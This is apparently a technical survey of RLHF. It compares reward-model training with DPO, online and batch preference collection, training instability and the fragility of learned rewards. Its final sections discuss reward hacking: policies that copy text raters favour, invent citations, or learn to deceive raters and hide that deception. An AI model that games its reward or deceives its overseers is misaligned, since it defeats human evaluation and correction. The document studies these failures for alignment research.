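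The same crowdworkers had also compared pairs of summaries. Using a reward model trained on these comparisons to choose the best of 64 drafts beat every fine-tuned model at every dataset size, but it required generating 64 summaries for each one used. Combining the reward model with the model fine-tuned on 5,000 revisions brought the figure to 50.8% in a separate evaluation, which suggests that the models learned different things from the two kinds of feedback.

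Scheurer and colleagues suspect that their two results differ mainly because of the comments. In the 2022 study, the researchers wrote the comments themselves and often said what the summary should include. The crowdworkers' comments in the second study were more varied. The similarity measure identified good revisions in the first study but did no better than chance in the second. A small dataset seems to need one consistent standard because it has too few examples for differences between raters to average out.

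It also needs a capable model. Asked to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. A version with about 7 billion parameters did so less than 9% of the time, and smaller versions less than 2%. Those results are from 2022 and 2023, and far smaller models can now follow such instructions, so this condition has become easier to meet.

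More recently, the *Skywork-Reward-V2* project (2025) reported gains from checking comparisons, and Asghari and colleagues (2026) reported gains from choosing uncertain pairs. These results support working on better judgments before adding more passes. However, both concern reward models, and neither involved repeated training on a small set.

A few examples are enough when they make it easy to recognise a good answer, as with a house style, a fixed format or a set of values the developer can write out. Solaiman and Dennison reported in 2021 that fine-tuning language models on a small dataset written to express chosen values made them follow those values more closely when answering questions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that tone, tact and creativity are harder to convey this way, because there is no single correct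 response to copy. They add that a fixed set of demonstrations does not reflect later changes in users' preferences. To keep the model up to date with those changes, a developer has to collect new examples and train it again.

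## Reward model or direct fitting on the same comparisons

DPO and reward-model training can use the same comparisons, so the extra work of training a reward model needs a justification. The argument for training one has four premises, and each has met a serious objection.

| Premise | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| Judging an answer is easier than producing one. | This depends on the task. For very short answers, the two are almost the same problem. |
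| A judge therefore needs fewer comparisons to train than a policy does. | The two networks are usually about the same size, so there are as many possible judges to choose from as policies. A policy can also learn to judge without learning to produce. |
| The judge's scores hold for outputs that nobody has compared. | Reward models cope better with new wordings, but policies fitted directly are as good or better at judging new subjects. |
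| Training on the scores gives people more of what they want. | Under heavy optimisation, a policy finds answers that the reward model overrates. |

A further objection applies to the whole argument, because it implies that the extra stage cannot help at all.

### Why the extra stage should gain nothing

All of a reward model's information about people's preferences comes from its comparisons and the language model it started from, and DPO has access to both. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. Scoring newly written answers adds no information about preferences either, because the scores come from a model trained on the old comparisons.

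Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under certain conditions both routes lead to the same policy. Any policy π defines a reward, which is the log-probability it gives to an answer:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x).

Suppose the available reward models are exactly the functions of the form r = log π, where π is a policy. Fitting a reward model then searches the same set of functions, with the same loss, as fitting a policy directly. In the simplest version of the proof, the reinforcement learning stage maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The best policy for this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. Since e^(log π) = π, reinforcement learning returns the same policy as direct fitting.

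Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and 73% of people prefer the first. The reward model learns a gap of 1 between them, and the best policy for that reward gives the first answer 73% of the time. Direct fitting matches the policy's odds to the votes, which also gives 73%.

A second theorem covers training with a KL penalty, where the direct method is DPO. It also requires that the policy network can represent the best possible policies. Both theorems hold no matter how few of the possible answers the comparisons cover. However, they assume that reward models and policies can express the same functions and that training finds the exact optimum. The first assumption is close to normal practice, since both networks usually start from the same language model and differ only in the last layer.

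### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether the two routes give the same result in practice. They used the comparisons OpenAI had collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train open language models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. Both routes started from the same supervised model and used the same comparisons, settings and DPO loss.

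In the reward-model route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. The policy then trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as a new pair. This procedure, called online DPO, differed from ordinary DPO only in the pairs used for training. The table shows how often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred the policy's summary to one written by a person. The results are from the revised *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and are averaged over three runs.

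| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO, one epoch | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| One epoch of DPO, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of updates from the same starting point, online DPO beat ordinary DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. After one epoch of DPO, the smaller model gained 2.5 points from a second epoch, compared with 9.6 from a round of online DPO. Online DPO used more compute because it required generating and ranking 25 summaries per post.

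To make DPO a strong baseline, the researchers tuned it until it scored well above earlier published results. To check whether online DPO was merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, they also scored policies on the objective that both approaches share, which combines the likelihood of the human choices with a KL penalty. A round of online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by this measure too, so ordinary DPO had not reached the optimum that the theorems assume.

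### Five explanations for the gap

One explanation is that fresh answers themselves improve training. A Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), stresses the role of on-policy sampling after finding that neither the coverage nor the quality of the older data could explain the gap by itself. Swamy and colleagues reply that the labels on fresh answers contain no new human judgments, and that one could in theory compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling. This shows that fresh answers add no information, but they could still help an imperfect training algorithm.

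Another explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to its starting point, because its loss lets probability move to answers that nobody has compared. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the starting policy never gives one such answer, but a policy trained with DPO can give it 90% of the time. PPO's KL penalty prevents this by ruling out answers that the starting policy never gives.

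The example depends on the starting policy never giving this answer. If it gave the answer one time in a million and β were 0.1, a reward model that overrated the answer by only 1.5 points would make the same bad policy optimal for PPO. In practice, PPO trains on answers it has sampled, and it would rarely sample this one. Sampling can therefore protect a policy from some of the reward model's mistakes, even though it adds no information.

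Swamy and colleagues accept that this problem contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. In earlier work, adding a KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap. SimPO, a direct method with no explicit tie to the starting policy, also does well on several benchmarks. In Swamy and colleagues' own experiments, both methods used the same form of regularisation. This last point is weaker than it looks, because the same formula may restrain a policy better when the training pairs are answers the policy itself generates.

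A third possibility is that online training is an easier optimisation problem. Both routes used the same loss, but redundant data can still make a solution easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original ones already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers almost tripled the number of prompts for online DPO. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. This is evidence that adding still more redundant data helps little, but the first batch could already have provided most of the benefit.

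Reward models might also make better use of varied data, as they certainly do in some problems. In a maze, for example, it is enough for learning a reward to see that people prefer routes that reach the exit without passing through a wall to all other routes, whereas learning the policy directly requires data that show the best direction in every cell. For summaries, the researchers removed the variety by using only pairs written by the supervised model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. DPO reached 56.8%, and a round of online DPO raised this to 65.2%, so the gap did not depend on varied data.

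The experiments supported the last of the five, that reward models generalise better to new answers. On held-out comparisons, the likelihood of the human choices was 0.593 under the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model and 0.526 under DPO's implicit reward. A policy fitted directly, without reference to the starting policy, scored 0.567. The three models ranked in the same order when the researchers used them for best-of-n sampling with large n. But the difference in generalisation still needs explaining, because the two networks are nearly identical and were trained on the same data.

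### Judging as the easier task

Swamy and colleagues propose that the difference comes from a generation-verification gap: judging an answer is simpler than producing a good one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. If people's preferences about summaries are fairly simple, the reward model can learn them from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Direct fitting searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are optimal only for complicated rewards.

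This is consistent with the information-theoretic objection. On this account, the reward model adds an assumption that people's preferences are simple, which happens to be a good one, but no data about those preferences. The researchers prove that direct fitting would give the same result if it could be limited to the same small set of policies, but the only practical way they know to impose that limit is to train a reward model first.

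Their evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write comes from best-of-n sampling. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one of the same size, and one much larger than the policy was no better, whereas larger policies clearly wrote better summaries. But the comparisons, rather than network size, may have limited all the reward models. The result may also be specific to summaries, since Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models generally improved faster with more data on a broad range of instructions.

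If the explanation is right, the advantage of the reward model should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. The researchers created two such cases with the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words, a model that can score every option can almost read off the best one. Online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, a much smaller gain than with full summaries.
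- **Matching a hidden text.** The researchers replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human-written one that the model never sees. To judge perfectly, a model would have to know the hidden summary, and then it could simply write it out. Online DPO changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second epoch of ordinary DPO raised it to 0.358.

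Both results match the prediction, but each change also affected something else. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a set of comparisons covers a larger share of them and DPO has less room to drift. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model could not have learned the hidden texts for new posts, and under almost any theory, training on a poor reward model won't help. The generation-verification gap is the explanation that held up best in these tests, but they do not isolate its effect.

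### Judging without being able to produce

The strongest challenge to this account concerns why DPO's implicit reward judges less accurately. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to its double role, since the network that judges is also the one that has to write. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that learning to judge does not require learning to write. An implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by no more than a factor of

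e^(δ/β).

With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. A policy that initially produces a correct answer one time in a trillion could therefore learn to judge every comparison correctly and still produce a correct answer less than once in 45 million attempts.

To test this, the researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but generally thought to be very hard to find. They trained two copies of a model with about 1 billion parameters to tell valid routes from invalid ones. The ordinary reward model was right on 98.0% of new pairs, and the implicit one on 99.3%. Yet the policy that defines the implicit reward produced no valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

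This removes one reason to expect a directly fitted policy to rank answers badly, but it also shows why ranking them well is not enough. The policy was almost perfect by DPO's own loss but useless at the task. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* reports a milder version of this pattern, in which policies trained on a fixed dataset were better at telling good answers from bad ones than policies trained on their own samples, but worse at writing good answers.

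Razin and colleagues trace the difference in accuracy to the words in the answers. If training changes only the last layer of an ordinary reward model, one step on a comparison changes the score of a new answer y in proportion to

h(x, y) · [h(x, y_c) − h(x, y_r)],

where h is the network's internal representation of the prompt and answer. The score rises if the new answer's representation resembles that of the chosen answer more than that of the rejected one, whatever words it contains. The corresponding formula for an implicit reward also depends on whether the answers share the same words. When two words could fill the same place in a sentence, making one more probable tends to make the other less so. Training on "Certainly" can therefore lower the score of "Of course".

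This effect can be large. In a small experiment, researchers trained models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases of those replies. The ordinary reward models were right every time. The implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing, although they had been perfect on the original replies.

The contrast was less extreme with realistic data and six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general conversations, ordinary reward models were usually more accurate on new conversations and on paraphrased or translated answers. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not focus on, the implicit rewards did as well or better. So there is better evidence that a reward model's scores hold for new wordings than for new subjects. This still favours reward models in many training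 runs, because a policy trained on familiar kinds of prompts mostly produces new wordings.

### Results with other training methods

If the advantage comes from the reward model, it should not depend on reinforcement learning. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SuperHF* by keeping the reward model and replacing PPO with supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the policy generates several answers, typically sixteen, and is then trained, with a KL penalty, to reproduce the one the reward model scores highest. The cycle then repeats.

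With 7-billion-parameter policies, SuperHF matched or exceeded PPO's reward scores. It was also easier to get working. In sweeps over training settings, the reward rose in 85% of SuperHF runs and 15% of PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. With the best settings found for each, the two were about equally stable. SuperHF took about six times as long to train, though the researchers had spent months tuning PPO.

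The same experiments also provide evidence for direct fitting. One baseline learned to imitate the preferred answers from 49,516 comparisons, without a reward model. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers, a SuperHF policy that had first learned to follow instructions got the highest overall rating, but it lost to the imitation baseline when the two were compared directly. Both PPO policies and the SuperHF policy trained from the raw language model got much lower ratings than the simpler baselines, so their reward scores poorly predicted GPT-4's preferences.

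Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They scored the results using models that were not used in training. The table gives helpfulness relative to a model released with the dataset. Rows two to four each add one change to the row above.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
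| Pairs with two unsafe answers removed | +2.46 | 80.8% |
| Pairs with two safe answers also removed | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Four rounds of DPO on new answers labelled by a reward model | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | 99.5% |

DPO's results depended heavily on the choice of data, and it could make a model helpful or safe but not both. Adding a reward model and fresh answers fixed the safety problem without PPO, but the model remained unhelpful. On a separate dialogue dataset, the results were closer. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. PPO's lead shrank when DPO also used fresh answers and a reward model, with GPT-4 preferring PPO's answers in 36% of cases and DPO's in 28%.

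The paper's largest differences were on programming contest problems, where PPO solved 22.4% and DPO solved none. But the reward there came from running the programs on test cases, so the result supports learning from fresh attempts rather than from a reward model. PPO also needed careful tuning. On a set of introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO reduced the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Larger batches and two other changes then raised it to 44.4%. A developer without the time to tune PPO might do better with direct fitting.

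### When a simple reward is a disadvantage

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, put the question of how much data each route needs into mathematical form. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features of the prompt and answer, and that the policy is built in a similar way from d_P features. With n comparisons, and leaving out constants and smaller factors, the error that comes from limited data is

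√(d_R / n) for the reward-model route, and d_P / (βn) for DPO.

If β is √(d_P / n), DPO's error is also √(d_P / n), and the two formulas differ only in the number of features. If the policy has ten times as many features as the reward, DPO then needs ten times as many comparisons to reach the same error. This supports the premise that a simpler reward model needs less data.

With a fixed β, which method has the smaller error depends on the number of comparisons, n, because DPO's error falls as 1/n and the reward model's only as 1/√n. For example, with 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and β = 0.1, the formulas give the reward model the smaller error up to a million comparisons and DPO the smaller error beyond that. However, a fixed β leaves both methods with some error that more data cannot remove.

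If the true reward is too complicated for the reward model to express, the reward-model method has an additional error that more comparisons can't reduce. DPO also has an additional error, but the developer can shrink it by adjusting β. The assumption of simplicity that helps a reward model learn from little data therefore hurts it when people's preferences are not simple. These results apply to fixed features and weighted sums. In language models, training changes the features, and nobody can determine d_R or d_P directly, so the formulas indicate which conditions favour each method but not which one a developer should choose.

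### Fresh comparisons without a reward model

A developer can also train on fresh answers without a reward model by asking for new comparisons throughout training. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) describes one such method. The algorithm cuts the policy's behaviour into short segments and pairs them at random, and several judges compare each pair. The algorithm then applies the Bradley-Terry formula in reverse to the share of votes for each segment, which gives an estimate of how much better that segment is than the other. It updates the policy directly from these estimates, limiting the size of each update as PPO does.

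Segments are easier to judge than whole runs, but very short ones don't show the consequences of an action. The best segment length increased with the amount of behaviour the judges could watch. On three simulated robot tasks, SP3O with a suitable segment length beat three other methods without reward models when the runs were longest. On the language task of making a 6-billion-parameter model less toxic, it beat online DPO and did about as well as P3O, an earlier method that compares whole answers. When the model wrote longer texts during training, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods did so more slowly.

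These experiments show that a policy can improve from comparisons alone, with no reward model to train or exploit. But none tested a method with a reward model, and none used human judges. In the robot tasks, the simulated judges' comparisons took into account how much reward the policy went on to collect after each segment, which a person watching a clip would have to guess. In the language task, a pretrained network that scores toxicity made the comparisons, so the feedback still came from a learned model.

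The main obstacle to direct fitting is the number of comparisons it needs. For robot runs of 1,000 steps cut into segments of 50, each update used about 900 pairs with 50 votes per pair, or about 4.5 million votes over 100 updates. On similar tasks, Christiano and colleagues used a reward model and 700 human comparisons, and came close to the results of training on the true reward. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest that a learned preference model could reduce the amount of human feedback needed, though it might bring back some of the problems of a reward model.

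## Fresh comparisons during training and the instability they bring

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the policy, because it learned from comparisons of the policy's earlier outputs. Suppose the starting policy writes short, plain letters of complaint, and people prefer the ones that mention a tenant's legal rights. After a few thousand updates, the policy writes letters packed with legal citations, some of them invented. Nobody has compared letters like these, so the reward model's scores for them may be wrong. If the scores are too high, training produces more such letters.

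In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that their reward models predicted human choices less reliably when both answers had high scores. They attribute this to a lack of data, because the early policies rarely wrote answers that scored so well. Fresh comparisons supply that data, but good answers are still harder to tell apart. Even the final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of choices between answers from the earliest policies and only 67% of choices between answers from the latest ones.

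### The Pong agent that would not score

Christiano and colleagues tested training without fresh comparisons by collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, where two players hit a ball back and forth and each scores when the other misses, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

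The likely reason is that a policy moving its paddle at random misses most balls and rarely scores. The early clips therefore taught the reward model that missing is bad but gave it little evidence that scoring is good. A few comparisons between an endless rally and a winning shot would probably have corrected this. The comparisons in this test were synthetic, so human error did not cause the failure. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

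### Learning from a moving target

Retraining on fresh comparisons changes the reward model, so the same behaviour can receive a different reward from one week to the next. Some of these changes are meaningless. For example, retraining could raise every score by 3, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. A baseline estimated from the old scores would then be 3 too low, and the next updates would reinforce good and bad behaviour alike. Normalising the rewards to a fixed mean and spread, as Christiano and colleagues did, removes this problem.

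Christiano et al. (2017) chose policy-gradient algorithms because these had worked before with changing rewards. For the robot tasks, they used an algorithm that limits the size of each update and usually relies on this limit to keep the policy exploring. If the reward changes after the policy has settled on one behaviour, the policy may never try the actions that now earn more. They therefore adjusted the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions, and left the algorithm's other settings at their usual values.

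The rate of new comparisons fell over time. In the Atari games, it was meant to halve after 5 million steps and reach about a tenth of its initial level by the end. To give new comparisons enough weight, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000. It made 200 passes over the first comparisons before the policy started learning, because the policy might learn bad behavior from an untrained reward model and be unable to unlearn it later.

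Even so, training was less stable than with the true reward, and the results varied more. The one-legged Hopper robot progressed unevenly because one contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that the contractors' irregular pace on the Atari games concentrated the comparisons in a few kinds of situation. This would help explain why human feedback sometimes led to worse results than the program's feedback.

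### Reward models that fail to train a second policy

A reward model that changes alongside a policy may work only for that policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing reward models after training and using each one to train a new policy from a random start. They used simulated raters, so they could measure the original and new policies by the true reward.

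In one experiment, Half-Cheetah, the two-legged robot, learned to run from 2,000 comparisons. McKinney and colleagues varied how much the first policy practised between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million. More practice made the first policy better but the second policy worse. With 8 million steps, most of the clips showed the robot already running well. The researchers suspect that the reward model therefore learned to distinguish good running from better running, but not how a robot that can barely move should begin, which is what a new policy has to learn first.

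A second experiment used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the policy earned rewards for staying in the inner room. The first policy mostly stayed there, so the comparisons gave little information about the outer room. Some reward models gave squares in the outer room higher scores than any square in the inner one. Some new policies trained on a single reward model did much better than the first policy, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the first. Averaging barely affected the first policy, so testing that policy alone would not have revealed the problem.

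These tasks are simple, and in a smaller grid, extra practice by the first policy did not make the second one noticeably worse. But the failures show that a good policy is weak evidence of a good reward model, because the reward model may have learned only the corrections that one policy needed. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method with this flaw learns a policy rather than a reward function. That may be enough for a developer who only wants the policy, but not for one who wants to reuse the reward model with a better algorithm or a larger network.

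Language models are probably less vulnerable, because a new policy usually starts from a model that already writes well, often the one that wrote many of the compared answers. Bai and colleagues collected almost all their comparisons on answers from models with 52 billion parameters, yet training on the resulting rewards still improved policies less than a fiftieth of that size. However, the comparisons are a safer lasting record of what people want than the reward model, because a developer can train a new reward model on all of them, including those about clumsy early behaviour.

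### Continuous labelling or batches

Projects differ in what they retrain and what they keep when new comparisons arrive.

| Project | New human comparisons | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Throughout the run | Keeps training on the latest 3,000 comparisons | Continues |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Throughout the run | Starts again 19 times, on all comparisons so far | Continues |
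| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Large batches | Starts again on all comparisons so far | Starts again from a supervised model |
| Bai and colleagues | Roughly weekly | Starts again on old and new comparisons | Starts again |

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes the most tightly coupled system for language models. Before the policy could write its nth training output, the system needed

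l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · [1 − (1 − n/M)²]

comparisons, where N₀ is the number collected before training, N the planned total and M the number of outputs in the run. Halfway through the run, 75% of the comparisons planned for the training period had to be in. If the labelers fell behind, training stopped and waited for them.

Continuous labelling seemed worth the effort for summaries. Labelers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on 60,000 comparisons of the original model's outputs in 64% of cases for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. Continuous labelling made almost no difference when the task was to make a text sound positive or descriptive. The summary results are less certain than they look, because they come from single training runs. In the same evaluation, labelers preferred a Reddit policy trained on 30,000 comparisons to the one trained on 60,000 in 60% of cases, which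 suggests that chance can produce gaps of this size.

Because of this coupling, a bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training broke the whole run, and the researchers could not easily work on one part at a time. The coupling also made quality control harder. The labelling company, Scale AI, tested its workers with questions whose answers it already knew. These questions used outputs from the original model, so they no longer looked like the real ones once the policy had changed. By the time the company identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's choices.

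The researchers recommended batches instead, and OpenAI used them for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Agreement between labelers and researchers improved. In the earlier project, when choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, labelers agreed with a researcher 38% of the time, while two researchers agreed 61% of the time. In the later project, which used pairs, the figures were 77% and 73%. Batches can't account for all of the improvement, because the researchers also trained the labelers more closely and gave them regular feedback.

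Labelers' standards can drift over a long project, so most batches included some comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. Each source's share of wins stayed roughly constant across batches, so the researchers found little sign of drift. But they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample. By the paper's count, only about 23% of the comparisons behind the final reward model included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The rest used only summaries from supervised models, best-of-n sampling and people.

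Bai and colleagues updated their models about once a week. They had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, which would have narrowed the new data, so they deployed several versions of the policy at once.

They also ran the best controlled test of fresh data. One policy used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons of early answers. The other used a reward model trained on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among early answers, best-of-n answers and answers from the weekly policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The gain therefore came from which answers people compared, not how many comparisons they made. The test does not show how much of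 the gain came from the weekly policies, since best-of-n sampling also supplies better answers without reinforcement learning.

Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for its chat models, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that its reward models improved as the data grew. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta began with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. Developers still have no settled rule for how often to update. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of feedback for an agent that builds towers in a virtual world, but leaves open how best to alternate training with human interaction. According to Lambert, the two main challenges of preference data are the need for comparisons of the current model's outputs and the cost and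 complexity of collecting them.

### Updating without new human labels

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, try to keep the reward model up to date without collecting new human comparisons. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, its internal representations as it processes an answer. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the answer, and the hidden states are given more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, R2M trains only this layer and the final scoring layer, which takes little extra computation.

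The training pairs come from the reward model's own scores. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, because a policy's answers become more alike as training goes on.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark that corrects for answer length, and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chat policy had 8 billion parameters and the summary policy 2.8 billion.

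| Reward model during policy training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Only the scoring layer updated, using its own rankings | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M's added layer present but never trained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks. The hidden states seem to contain useful information, since replacing them with random noise reduced the chat result to 25.4%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. But updating only the scoring layer made the summaries much worse than leaving the reward model fixed, so frequent updates don't necessarily improve results.

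R2M also can't fully replace fresh human comparisons, because its updates treat the reward model's own top-scored answer as the preferred one. If the reward model overrates letters with invented citations, the next update may treat such a letter as preferred. Some of the gain may also come from faster learning instead of better judgment, since R2M includes a term that widens the gaps between scores, which increases the reward variance. Without that term, the chat result was 32.3%, so the term accounts for about 2 of the 6 points gained.

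*CAFE* (2026) deals with the moving target by alternating between two stages of training. One network acts as both a search agent and the critic that gives it feedback. The agent trains for 100 steps, then the network makes one pass over preference pairs taken from its own attempts, and the cycle runs five times. The researchers used a small step size in the second stage to avoid overwriting what the agent had learned.

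### When the optimiser is the problem

Training can also become unstable when the reward model never changes. Bai and colleagues kept each reward model fixed while a policy trained, but still had to stop some unstable runs early. Smaller policies were harder to keep stable, probably because their answers differed from the large models' answers used in the comparisons. Many of Mukobi and colleagues' PPO runs also diverged with a fixed reward model. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the whole procedure as unstable and highly sensitive to its settings.

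Chance matters as well. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, runs with the same KL penalty but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting policy. The researchers therefore adjusted the penalty's weight β during some runs to reach a chosen KL divergence:

new β = β · (1 + 0.1e),

where e is the relative distance from the target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the KL divergence is 50% above the target, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2% at each update until the policy moves back.

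The value model, the network that PPO uses to predict rewards, can also cause instability. When it shares parameters with the policy, training the value model early on can partly destroy what the policy has already learned. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports clearly higher rewards with separate networks, though they use more memory. Bai and colleagues found that training was usually more stable when PPO made several passes over each batch of the policy's answers. These passes reuse the policy's own outputs, so they don't carry the risk of overtraining that comes with repeating human comparisons.

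The evidence that a changing reward causes instability is weaker. In 2017, the same algorithms were less stable with a learned reward than with the true one, so the optimiser alone can't explain the difference. But the learned reward was also less accurate, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its errors from the effect of its changes. Hopper's uneven progress is more direct evidence, though it comes from one run. With batches, the reward model stays fixed while each policy trains, so a changing reward can't be why a run fails. This makes problems easier to diagnose, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for recommending batches.

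### Do repeated updates make a flawed reward model safe enough?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much it matters that a policy can exploit its reward model. Optimists argue that because the policy is the product, the reward model only has to be right about behaviour the policy is likely to try before the next batch of comparisons. Each batch then allows a little more training. On this view, an exploitable reward model mainly wastes human labour, and companies have good reason to fix the failures because they show up early and make products worse. The Pong result fits this view, since continued feedback was enough to prevent the endless rallies.

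The main objection is that people may not supply fresh comparisons fast enough. The comparisons help only if they arrive before the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's current errors. This may be feasible when training mostly brings out abilities that a language model already has. Teaching it to outperform every person at a task could require far more training, and people might not be able to keep up. Developers would also be tempted to use cheaper rewards instead.

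Another objection is that a late correction may not undo the damage. If a policy has already earned high rewards for deceiving its raters, training it with new comparisons that penalise the deception raters catch might remove the habit or teach the policy to deceive in ways they don't notice. Optimists doubt that exploiting a reward model's mistakes leads to anything so dangerous. None of the experiments described here tests which outcome is more likely.

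One proposed safeguard is to roll the policy back. The developer trains it, collects comparisons of the result, discards the new policy and retrains from the earlier version with the corrected reward model. This repeats until people approve of the outcome, so the final policy was never rewarded for the behaviour they caught. The process requires more comparisons and computing, and the extra amount needed would measure how unreliable the reward model is. Bai and colleagues already did something similar by training each policy from scratch, whereas the continuous systems kept correcting a single policy throughout.

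Updating the reward model on fresh comparisons, however often, does not correct a mistake that the raters keep making. During the continuous labelling project, labelers rewarded summaries that simply copied sentences from the original text, and the researchers did not catch this in time to penalise it. Each new batch of comparisons therefore trained the reward model to favour copying.

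## How policies exploit learned rewards

Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that people would not endorse. A policy can do this by copying whole sentences because raters like copying, or by finding an answer that the reward model overrates by accident. These two cases need different remedies, and telling them apart requires specifying which human judgments the definition refers to.

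*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the score used in training, the verdict of a rater with limited time, and the verdict experts would reach without a time limit. Developers want the expert verdict, but it costs too much to collect on a large scale, so reward models learn from raters' verdicts instead.

Suppose a policy fills letters to landlords with invented legal citations, and the letters score highly. If raters would reject such a letter, the reward model has made an error, probably because its training comparisons included nothing like it. If raters would accept the letter because they never look citations up, the reward model has correctly learned a flawed judgment. Alternatively, the developer may have combined two reasonable rewards, one for accuracy and one for pleasing the user, and given the second too much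 weight.

| Source of the exploit | Training score | Rater's verdict | Expert's verdict | Do fresh comparisons help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model errs on outputs unlike its training data | High | Low | Low | Yes |
| The reward model copies a bias of its raters | High | High | Low | Only if raters judge differently |
| Several reward signals combine badly | High | Varies | Low | Only if they outweigh the other signals |

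A stricter definition of reward hacking counts only cases where optimising the proxy lowers the expected true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this definition to Skalse and colleagues. It suits mathematical proofs, but it would exclude a policy that makes as many errors as before and hides them better. The same survey groups exploits by their target, such as surface features of the text or the tests that check a program. This grouping is less useful for choosing a remedy because it puts all padded answers together, whether the raters or the reward model caused the problem.

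### Errors on outputs nobody compared

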